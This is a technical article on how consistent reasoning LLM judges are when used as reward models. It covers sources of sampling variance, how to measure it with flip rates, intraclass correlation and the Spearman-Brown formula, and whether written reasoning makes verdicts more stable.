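# Reasoning judges as reward models: how consistent their verdicts are, and how to spend compute on reasoning length and repeated samples

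## What a reasoning judge is and why its verdicts vary

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a signal of how good the answer is. Developers use this signal mostly in reinforcement learning. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use the signal without any training in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that human feedback gives high-quality signals but is too expensive to scale, so automated scorers have replaced much of it.

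Many of these scorers are language models, and a language model used this way is called a judge. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer on its own. In pairwise preference, it picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Some judges write a critique before giving a verdict. If you ask such a judge about the same answer twice, it can write different critiques and reach different verdicts. This is a problem for training on the verdicts, because the same answer may be rewarded in one call and not in the next.

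### Three ways to produce a score

A language model reads text and assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The three main kinds of reward model differ in how they use such a model. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) give formulas for all three in *Generative Verifiers*, where x is the problem and y is the proposed solution.

A classifier ignores the model's ability to write. It passes the problem and the solution through the network once and returns a single number:

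$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_{cls})$$

Here $z_{cls}$ is one raw output of the network, and the sigmoid function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues train theirs on solutions labeled correct or incorrect. For open-ended answers, developers more often use Bradley-Terry training, which fits the scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. A Bradley-Terry score has no fixed scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that a value such as -14.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

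A direct judge keeps the vocabulary. Its input ends with a question I, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

The software reads this probability directly from the network's output, without sampling a token. Wang and colleagues use a related score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", and let the user specify a principle to judge by, such as clarity of guidance.

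A reasoning judge first writes a trace v, which is its critique or chain of thought, and only then gives the verdict:

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{CoT})$$

$I_{CoT}$ is an instruction to reason, and ~ means that the model samples the trace v from its own distribution over traces. The score now depends on v, which is random.

The names used in the literature don't reliably show which kind of judge a model is. "Generative reward model" covers judges with and without a trace; *GRAM-R²* (2025) treats the reasoning as an optional step before the label. Wang and colleagues call their one-token Yes/No model a "ScalarRM", although it is a direct judge by the definitions above. A generative verifier is a generative reward model that decides whether a solution is correct, with or without reasoning first, and takes its score from the probability of a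 word such as "Yes". Some systems are hybrids. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model samples a trace, and a second model reads it and assigns a numerical reward. The output of such a system is a scalar, but it still varies because the trace is sampled.

People accept that randomness mainly to gain accuracy on hard material. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares a pairwise reasoning judge with a direct judge that shares its base model and training data. At 32 billion parameters, the two score almost the same on the benchmark RewardBench overall (91.2 for the reasoning judge, 90.4 for the direct one), but the reasoning judge leads by 98.3 to 90.9 in the benchmark's reasoning category. The direct judge is ahead on the harder chat comparisons, 85.1 to 81.1. Reasoning is also much slower. Wang and colleagues put their one-token model at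 under 0.1 seconds per task and reasoning judges at over 10 seconds.

### One answer, from prompt to reward

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the task is to calculate how much Tim saves by replacing his 60-dollar cable package with streaming services. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution does not account for the word "each", so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16 and gives a saving of 42 dollars instead of 34.

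The reasoning judge receives the problem, the solution and the instruction "Let's verify step by step." It then writes a trace one token at a time, with each token depending on all the tokens before it. In the published example, the judge reaches the third step, calculates that two services at 10 dollars come to 20 before the discount, and marks the step as incorrect. The trace is followed by the question of whether the answer is correct, and the judge outputs its verdict token, "No". Ordinary software then turns the verdict into a reward, which may be the probability of "Yes" at that position, or simply 1 or 0 depending on which word the judge printed.

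A pairwise judge needs an extra step to score several answers. The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* ends its output by naming the preferred answer in a fixed format. The system runs many of these comparisons and converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

On the cable problem, the classifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999, while the reasoning judge gave it 0.0015. The judge's score comes from voting, which means sampling several traces for one item and combining their verdicts by majority or average. Many papers call this self-consistency. Zhang and colleagues average over 32 traces by default.

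The cable example is a showcase, and another of their examples is more informative about variance. In it, a solution to a question about the equation of a line contains an algebra error. The published trace catches the error, but the average score after voting is 0.438. Such traces tend to end in a fairly confident yes or no, so probably somewhat over half of them caught the error and the rest approved the solution. If so, a single call would have approved a wrong solution more than 40% of the time.

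In reinforcement learning, the rewards usually go to an algorithm such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model being trained writes several answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. GRPO scores each rollout against the mean and spread of the rewards in its group, so one wrong verdict also changes the scores of the other rollouts.

### Where chance enters

The largest source of chance is deliberate. Before a language model picks a token, it divides its raw scores $z_i$ by a number called the temperature, $\gamma$, and converts the results into probabilities:

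$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

The model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the most probable tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A thousand-token trace takes a thousand draws. Most only change the phrasing, but a few determine whether the judge recomputes a step or copies it, and the rest of the trace depends on that choice.

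Sampling the verdict token can add further randomness. If the probability of "Yes" after a given trace is 0.9, software that reads the probability gets 0.9 every time for that trace, but software that has the judge print a word gets "No" one time in ten. The next section sets out a variance decomposition for measuring how much each source contributes.

Greedy decoding removes only the deliberate part of this variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers slightly changes the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, attributes most of the remaining variation to server load, because the number of requests a server handles together changes the order of the additions, and users can't control what others send. The post reports that 1,000 runs of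 one prompt at temperature zero on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A rounding error can change a token only where the top two candidates are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that such near-ties are common in models that write long reasoning. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of graphics card, card count and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with 1.71 points for a 7-billion-parameter model without long reasoning. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on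 that test almost disappeared. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, so the amount of variation may be different for judges, but rounding errors can also change tokens at near-ties when a judge writes long traces.

Measurements on judges confirm that temperature zero does not settle the matter, though they disagree widely about how much instability is left:

- Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four commercial judges ten times each at temperature zero, with an explanation before each verdict. On pairwise benchmarks the share of run pairs with different verdicts went from 0.13% for the steadiest judge to 9.7% for the least steady.
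- Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 prompts, again at temperature zero and on a fixed model version. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts.

Part of the gap probably comes from which answers were compared. Ayyagari compared recent models' answers with much older reference answers, so many of the comparisons were easy, and verdicts vary mostly on close ones. His figures may also be too low, because he did not rule out that the server sometimes returned a stored reply. Neither result establishes why verdicts vary, and Ayyagari presents rounding and server load only as hypotheses.

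In Yorke's rerun, the tested model's overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but much less so for reinforcement learning, where each verdict determines the reward for an individual answer.

Engineers can now eliminate the numerical variation. With the modified arithmetic routines from Thinking Machines, all 1,000 Feynman runs were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving system that does the same with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also accepts a random seed for each request, so even a call above temperature zero repeats exactly. But a fixed seed only makes the judge return the same trace each time. If 44% of possible traces approve a wrong solution, the seed may select one of those, and the judge will then repeat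 the error on every run.

### What sampling variance leaves out

Sampling variance is the variance in a judge's verdicts over repeated calls with the same prompt and answer. Papers on judges use "inconsistency" for this and for several other things, which need different remedies.

| Kind of inconsistency | What differs between two calls | Effect of voting over identical calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | Nothing | Shrinks it |
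| Position bias | The order of the two answers | Leaves it |
| Sensitivity to wording | The phrasing of the instructions | Leaves it |
| Disagreement between judges | The judge model | Leaves it |
| Systematic error | Nothing; the comparison is with the truth | Leaves it |

A judge can be consistent when rerun on the same input but inconsistent when the order of the answers changes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured both kinds of consistency in 15 judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on the benchmark MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it also had the most position bias, changing its verdict on 18.9% of items when the two answers were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less repeatable, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5%. Someone who had only rerun the judges would have picked Qwen, despite its sensitivity to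 order. Pointwise scoring avoids position bias because the judge sees only one answer at a time, and Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for their pointwise design.

The two are easy to mix up in an experiment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times. At temperature 1, about 14% of verdicts on average differed from the majority. At temperature zero, the figures were 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes this remaining variation to the servers. But the main protocol also shuffled the order of the answers. A judge with no randomness that always preferred the first answer would split its votes evenly under such a shuffle, and one question did reach a 50% flip rate at temperature zero. So these figures are better read as an upper bound on sampling variance.

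Random variation can also be mistaken for sensitivity to wording, because a noisy judge changes some verdicts even when the wording stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement with itself under one wording. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement below that baseline on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 on the next most affected task.

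Changing the judge can matter more than either. Yagubyan's two judge models had the same majority winner on 22 of 29 questions. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other, such as a newer version and an older one. The expected order held in every rerun of his main judge for 12 pairs, but only 8 pairs kept it under every judge used to test them.

Systematic error is the gap between a judge's average verdict and the truth. The classifier on the cable problem has negligible sampling variance, and it will keep scoring the wrong solution at 0.999 no matter how many times it is run. Position bias and sensitivity to wording also become systematic errors once a developer has fixed the order and the prompt. They shift the average verdict, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of that shifted average.

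A developer who wants to use a reasoning judge as a reward model therefore has to find out how noisy the judge is on the answers it will score. The developer also has to decide whether the judge should reason at all, since a direct judge replies in about a hundredth of the time. If it should, the developer has to choose how many traces to sample per item, K, and how many tokens to allow in each, L. With a fixed compute budget, raising one means lowering the other, because the compute needed for a verdict grows roughly with K times L.

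## How to measure the variance of a judge's verdicts

To measure how noisy a judge is, a developer runs it many times on the same answers and counts how often the verdict changes. The result can easily be misleading, because something other than chance may change between calls, or the summary statistic may depend more on the answers than on the judge.

### Setting up the repeated calls

1. Choose items like the ones the judge will score in use. For reinforcement learning, that means several rollouts to each prompt from the model in training, not a mixture of excellent and terrible answers.
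2. Fix the judge's version, the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, the temperature and the limit on output length. To study position bias as well, run each order as its own batch and compute the variance inside each batch.
3. Call the judge K times on every item, with a fresh trace each time. Don't reuse a random seed, and check that the server doesn't return stored replies.
4. Save every trace with its verdict, and count outputs that have no readable verdict separately.

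Unreadable verdicts can be common. In an early set-up of Ayyagari's experiment, about 24% of one judge's outputs had no usable verdict, compared with almost none of the other judge's. Some responses exceeded the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. Ayyagari then required structured output with an explanation field followed by a verdict field, and the failures fell to about zero. Dropping the damaged outputs instead would have removed the longest traces from the sample, and a judge may write at length because the case is close.

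A few calls on each of many items are enough to estimate a judge's average instability, but not to show which items are unstable. If a judge gives the minority verdict on an item 10% of the time, three calls will all agree 73% of the time, and ten calls will all agree 35% of the time. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each judge three times over whole benchmarks and found no significant change in overall consistency when they tried up to ten runs. Yagubyan wanted figures for individual questions and used 50 trials for each, which still gives a standard error of 7 percentage points on an evenly split question.

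### Variance and flip rate for one item

Suppose a judge chooses between answers A and B, and let p be the probability that it picks A. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the sampling variance of the verdict is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = p(1-p)$$

If a judge gives verdict A with probability p on repeated calls with the same input, the variance of its verdict is p(1-p), counting A as 1 and B as 0. The variance is zero for a judge that always gives the same verdict and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at an even split. The flip rate is the probability that two independent calls disagree. The first call can give A and the second B, or the other way round, so the flip rate is 2p(1-p). A judge with p = 0.7 has a variance of 0.21 and a flip rate of 0.42.

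Because p isn't known exactly, we have to estimate it, and putting the observed share of A verdicts into the formula underestimates the variance on average. With K calls, the expected result is (K-1)/K of the true variance, so with three calls it is a third too low. Multiplying by K/(K-1) corrects this. Another method is to calculate the share of all pairs of calls on the item that have different verdicts. This needs no correction and also works when the judge can declare a tie.

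Papers define "flip rate" in different ways. Yagubyan defines it as the share of calls that differ from the item's most common verdict, which is 0.30 for the judge with p = 0.7. He takes his average of about 14% to mean that one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The share that would change is probably higher, because the original call may have been one of the minority verdicts. Ignoring ties, an average minority share of 14% means that two calls disagree between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how the instability is distributed across questions.

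In his data, the minority share varies widely across questions. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on at least eight of the 29 questions, and each had a minority share above 20% on eight others. The unstable verdicts were mostly on coding, writing and reasoning questions. An average of 14% describes almost none of these questions, so it makes sense to publish the distribution too.

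An average over many items can also vary far less than the scores of individual items, as it did in Yorke's rerun of GPT-4.1. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, GPT-OSS-120B rescored three models' answers five times at temperature 0.7. No model's mean score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper calls the metric highly reproducible. But only 86 to 90% of the 9,045 samples kept the same score in all five runs.

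### Within-trace and between-trace variance

In a reasoning judge, it's possible to separate the variance that comes from the trace from the variance that comes from the verdict token. For a trace v, let q(v) be the probability that the verdict after it is A. Averaged over all the traces the judge might write, q equals p. The total variance then splits exactly:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,q(1-q)\,]}_{\text{within-trace}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{between-trace}}$$

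We can check this by expanding both terms. The within-trace term is p - E[q²] and the between-trace term is E[q²] - p², so their sum is p - p², or p(1-p). This is a case of the law of total variance. *MMR1* (2025) applies the same identity to models that solve problems, with the correctness of the final answer in place of the verdict.

In an invented example, a direct judge outputs "A" with probability 0.7. A reasoning judge built on the same model generates a trace favouring A 70% of the time, and after such a trace it outputs "A" with probability 0.98. The other 30% of its traces favour B, and after those it outputs "A" with probability 0.05.

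The judge's overall probability of "A" is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.701. The within-trace variance is 0.7 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.028. The between-trace variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 - 0.05)², or about 0.182.

| | Direct judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of "A" | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| Within-trace variance | 0.210 | 0.028 |
| Between-trace variance | 0 | 0.182 |
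| Total variance | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Variance if software reads the probability of "A" | 0 | 0.182 |

Reasoning moves most of the randomness from the choice of verdict to the trace, without reducing the total. After any one trace, the reasoning judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, yet two calls still disagree 42% of the time. As the last row of the table shows, reading the probability of "A" instead of sampling a word removes all of the direct judge's variance but only 13% of the reasoning judge's. To reduce the rest, the developer has to average over traces or change the judge.

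There is some evidence that real judges behave this way. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to use the verdict token's probability to tell whether a judge had come close to a different verdict. The output format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the judge had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning, and the token only copied it. This is consistent with a small within-trace variance, but it covers only one output format and doesn't measure how the variance splits. Haldar and Hockenmaier used judges that reason, but they say they did not examine how traces relate to consistency.

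Measuring the split takes little extra work if the model's token probabilities are available. The developer samples a set of traces for one item and reads q at the verdict position after each. The mean of q(1-q) estimates the within-trace part, and the sample variance of the q values estimates the between-trace part. The software has to find the right position. *Cherry-pick Override* describes an earlier attempt in which the judge had to answer with a single letter, and the main alternatives at that position were punctuation and fragments of text, not the other verdicts.

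Without token probabilities, the developer can feed each saved trace back to the judge and sample the verdict M times. The share of A verdicts estimates q, but its sampling error inflates the estimated variance between traces by the within-trace variance divided by M, so the developer has to subtract this amount. If a provider hides the judge's reasoning, neither method works and the developer can measure only the total variance.

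### Comparing the noise with the differences between answers

A sampling variance doesn't show by itself whether a judge is good enough. Noise of half a point is harmless when the answers differ by five points and ruinous when they differ by a tenth of a point. The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts the two on one scale:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the judge's average score from item to item, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the sampling variance, averaged over items. An ICC of 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from differences between items, and 0 means that it all comes from noise. Papers label the single-run figure ICC(2,1) or ICC(3,1), depending on whether a shift in all the scores from one run to the next counts as disagreement. Identical calls should not produce such a shift, so the two figures should be nearly equal. A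 "k" in place of the 1 denotes the reliability of an average over k runs.

Yagubyan had two judges score each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale, and found intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.58 and 0.77. Pooled over both judges, 45% of the variance in the scores was noise. The judges saw only one answer per call, so the shuffled order that complicates his pairwise results doesn't affect these scores. But he had chosen closely matched answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little difference between them for the judges to detect.

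The noise in his scores had a standard deviation of 0.60 points. A judge with exactly this noise would have an ICC of 0.92 on answers whose true averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, but only 0.41 if that standard deviation were 0.5 points, as it might well be for rollouts to one prompt. GRPO compares rewards only within a group of rollouts to one prompt, so the ICC within such groups is the one that matters for training. An ICC from a varied benchmark will usually overstate the judge's reliability for this purpose.

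Easy items have the same effect on pairwise verdicts. If a judge tosses a coin on 20 close pairs and always gives the same verdict on each of 80 easy ones, half of them for A, its average variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The variance of p from pair to pair is 0.20, so the ICC is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80, which many people would accept as good even though the ICC on the close pairs alone is zero.

Real scores show a similar pattern. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model had a single-run ICC of 0.935, but two of its runs gave exactly the same score to only 36% of the answers. The average difference between runs was 0.24 points, which is small on this scale but enough to change the order of two nearly equal answers. DeepSeek had a close ICC of 0.977,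 but its exact agreement was 72%, twice that of the GPT model.

It is possible for a reliability coefficient to contain no information about the judge's noise. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how strongly a test's yes/no items correlate with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts against a rubric and 0.5231 on reference verdicts with no scoring errors. The 0.52 therefore reflects the set of responses, not the judge's reliability. The judge scored each response only once, and a single pass can't show how much its verdicts would differ on a second.

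For verdicts in categories, Haldar and Hockenmaier use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement between runs with the disagreement to expect by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

They give a good reason for the correction. If one of two labels applies 95% of the time, two raters who assign labels blindly at that rate will agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance. They tested three open models at temperature 0.6, with 0.8 as the usual threshold for good agreement:

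| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (is a summary faithful to its source?) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench (which of two conversations is better?) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

No model reached the threshold. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench items. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, all three had low alphas for fluency, although DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence. I don't attribute the low alphas entirely to inconsistent judging, because alpha also depends on the spread of the ratings.

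 If most summaries are about equally fluent, the disagreement expected by chance is small, and even a few changed ratings pull alpha down.

### How reliability grows with more runs

Averaging K runs leaves the differences between items alone and divides the noise variance by K. Substituting $\sigma_w^2/K$ for $\sigma_w^2$ in the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single run:

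$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge plans for an asteroid-mining competition against 26 yes/no criteria, with one point for each criterion met. To check the judge's consistency, they had it score 20 of GPT-5's plans five times each. The single-run ICC was 0.748, and the ICC of the five-run average was 0.937, which matches the formula: 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937.

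It also shows how fast the returns from extra runs diminish. Reliability rises from 0.748 with one run to 0.856 with two, 0.899 with three and 0.967 with ten. Going from ten runs to twenty adds less than 0.02. These projections depend on the single-run reliability, which 20 plans don't estimate very precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.87. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take two runs at the top of this range and seven at the bottom.

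*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) points out that the formula assumes exchangeable raters, which is only roughly true of a panel of different models. Repeated calls to one judge fit the assumption much better. To compute the reliability of the average directly from data, *CoEval* (2026) gives

$$\mathrm{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{MSR - MSE}{MSR}$$

for a panel of k judges, and the same expression works with k runs in place of k judges. MSR is k times the variance of the item averages, and MSE is the variance left after removing the averages of items and runs.

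Spearman-Brown applies to averaged scores. For majority verdicts, Yagubyan drew smaller sets of trials from his data and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One trial matched 87% of the time, three about 90%, eleven 95% and twenty about 97%, with little gain after that. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong, although Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes.

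### What temperature contributes

All these figures hold only for the temperature at which the judge ran. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much of the noise comes from temperature, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before data collection. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation between repeated runs made up 7.8% of the total variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points.

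Eleven of the models also scored a subset of the essays at temperature zero. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the model, and one model became fully deterministic at zero. The average scores changed little, by at most 9 points in either direction.

The same may not hold for a reasoning judge. Sunkavalli capped replies at 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the score, so his results describe direct judges. In the invented example above, greedy decoding would act like a fixed seed and move the reasoning judge's probability of "A" from 0.70 to either 0.98 or 0.05. This would remove almost all the variance but could introduce a systematic error on this item.

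Haldar and Hockenmaier found that with sampling turned off, their judges' accuracy on SummaC was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average for a single sampled run. They conclude that consistency trades off against accuracy, but the evidence is thin because the drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. A majority vote over three sampled runs made a clearer difference, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

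A judge's verdicts can vary even at temperature zero, so the variance is still worth measuring. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o mini ten times on each of 200 items per task, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Scores for the same item still had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the metric.

### Why accuracy belongs beside the variance

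A judge that always says "A" has a flip rate of zero. More generally, let t be the correct verdict, again with 1 for A and 0 for B. The probability that a single verdict is wrong splits into a systematic part and a noise part:

$$\mathbb{E}[(V-t)^2] = (p-t)^2 + p(1-p)$$

For the judge with p = 0.7, the noise part is 0.21 whichever answer is correct. If A is correct, the systematic part is 0.09 and the judge errs 30% of the time. If B is correct, the systematic part is 0.49 and the judge errs 70% of the time. A developer can estimate p by calling the judge repeatedly, but needs a trusted label to tell which case applies.

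Sunkavalli's essay judges show that a judge can be very consistent but inaccurate. Nine of the twelve reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, and their correlations with the human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56. The most severe judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a typical error of 243 points after averaging three runs. Assuming its noise was average for the study, averaging infinitely many runs would have reduced this error by only a point or two.

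The human scores for these essays came from online correction platforms and contain errors, which cause some of the gap. Sunkavalli therefore also used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had scored. There was only one set where the best judge came closer to the human scores than the two raters came to each other.

Dalerci and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they compared three judge models on the same items. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times the run-to-run figure for GPT-4o mini. Rerunning one judge can't reveal these differences, but testing it on a modest number of labelled items can. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset from 30 human-scored essays. Subtracting that offset cut the average error on new essays from 191 points to 162.

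## Whether written reasoning makes verdicts more consistent

Written reasoning can increase or reduce the consistency of a judge's verdicts. The sampling variance is p(1-p), where p is the probability of a given verdict, so repeated verdicts on an item agree more often if reasoning moves p away from one half. Whether it does depends mostly on whether different reasoning traces about the same item reach the same conclusion.

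### Why traces converge or diverge

Reasoning traces tend to reach the same verdict when they include a fact that settles the case. In the cable-package problem, a judge that skims the solution may accept 8 dollars as the price of the streaming bundle, but one that recomputes the step gets 16 dollars in nearly every trace, however it words the calculation. The average score for that wrong solution was 0.0015. If the judge printed "Yes" with that probability, two calls would disagree about 0.3% of the time.

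A checkable fact makes verdicts consistent only if the judge finds it in most of its traces. The algebra error in the line-equation problem is as objective as the pricing error, but the average score on that problem was 0.438, so two calls would disagree 49% of the time. Yagubyan's two small judges were also unstable on some coding and reasoning questions, even though a more capable judge could often prove one answer wrong.

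Traces tend to diverge on close or subjective cases, where no single fact decides the verdict. Suppose a user asks for advice on resigning from a job and gets a thorough answer A and a brief answer B. A direct judge outputs "A" with probability 0.85. A reasoning judge emphasizes completeness in 60% of its traces, and in those it outputs "A" with probability 0.97. In the other 40%, it emphasizes brevity and outputs "A" with probability 0.05. Its overall probability of "A" is therefore 0.60, and its flip rate is 48%, compared with 26% for the direct judge. Each trace still reads like a clear argument for its verdict, because once the judge has written a criterion, all the later tokens depend on it.

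A confident verdict in one trace is therefore no evidence that the verdict in the next will match. Even when the verdicts do match, they can be wrong, since nearly all the traces may contain the same mistake.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that shifting criteria cause inconsistency. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced the share of pairs on which the verdict depended on the order of the answers by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking by 11.0%. These reductions are modest, so either shifting criteria cause only a small part of the inconsistency, or a written rubric leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

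### The spread of scores after a single trace

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared judging with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained specifically for judging. They judged 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous, earning one point for picking the right answer and half a point for a tie.

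The judge evaluated answers in three formats. In pointwise scoring, it gave each answer a score from 1 to 9 in a separate call. In pairwise scoring, it scored both answers in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking it only named the better one. In both pairwise formats, the judge saw the answers in each order, and the two results were combined.

They also compared two ways of reading the verdict. The mode is the most probable verdict token, which greedy decoding outputs. The mean is the average of all possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and gives another answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. The two answers tie on the mode, which is 8 for both, but their means are 7.6 and 8.4.

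Such ties are common. With direct pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the mode produced a tie on 17% of GPT-4o's comparisons and 35% of Llama's. On those pairs, the mean's accuracy was 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Using a scale of 1 to 99 raised GPT-4o's tie rate to 20% and lowered Llama's only to 24%. Across all judges, formats and test categories, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. Penalizing answers whose scores had a long lower tail raised accuracy slightly further, for example from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama on RewardBench.

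With the mean, direct judging was more accurate than reasoning in 30 of the 40 scoring cases. The picture was very different for pairwise ranking, as these RewardBench accuracies show (in %, using the mean):

| Judge | Pointwise, with reasoning | Pointwise, direct | Pairwise ranking, with reasoning | Pairwise ranking, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
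| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

GPT-4o gained little from direct pointwise scoring, so the result applies mostly to the small models. In pairwise ranking, however, these models needed the reasoning. Prometheus scored 75.4% on MT-Bench with it and 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. When prompted for two scores instead of a choice, Prometheus reached 80.9% without reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that giving two scores is a kind of intermediate step.

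Removing written reasoning raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 percentage points when the verdict was the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. Most of the advantage of judging without reasoning therefore came from the distribution over scores, which a single printed score omits.

The reason seems to be that a reasoning trace narrows this distribution. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without. That is about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the nine-point scale. Reasoning reduced the spread in every comparison reported for GPT-4o and Llama. In pairwise ranking on RewardBench, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 for GPT-4o and from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama, whose verdicts often remained uncertain even after it wrote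 its explanation. The paper calls this effect sharpening, meaning that the judge's initial uncertainty disappears as it commits to one line of reasoning.

The judges wrote their traces with greedy decoding, so there was one trace per item, and the narrower spread measures only how much the scores vary after that trace. A second trace, sampled at a higher temperature, might have led to a different score with an equally narrow spread around it. The experiment therefore can't show that reasoning makes a judge more consistent.

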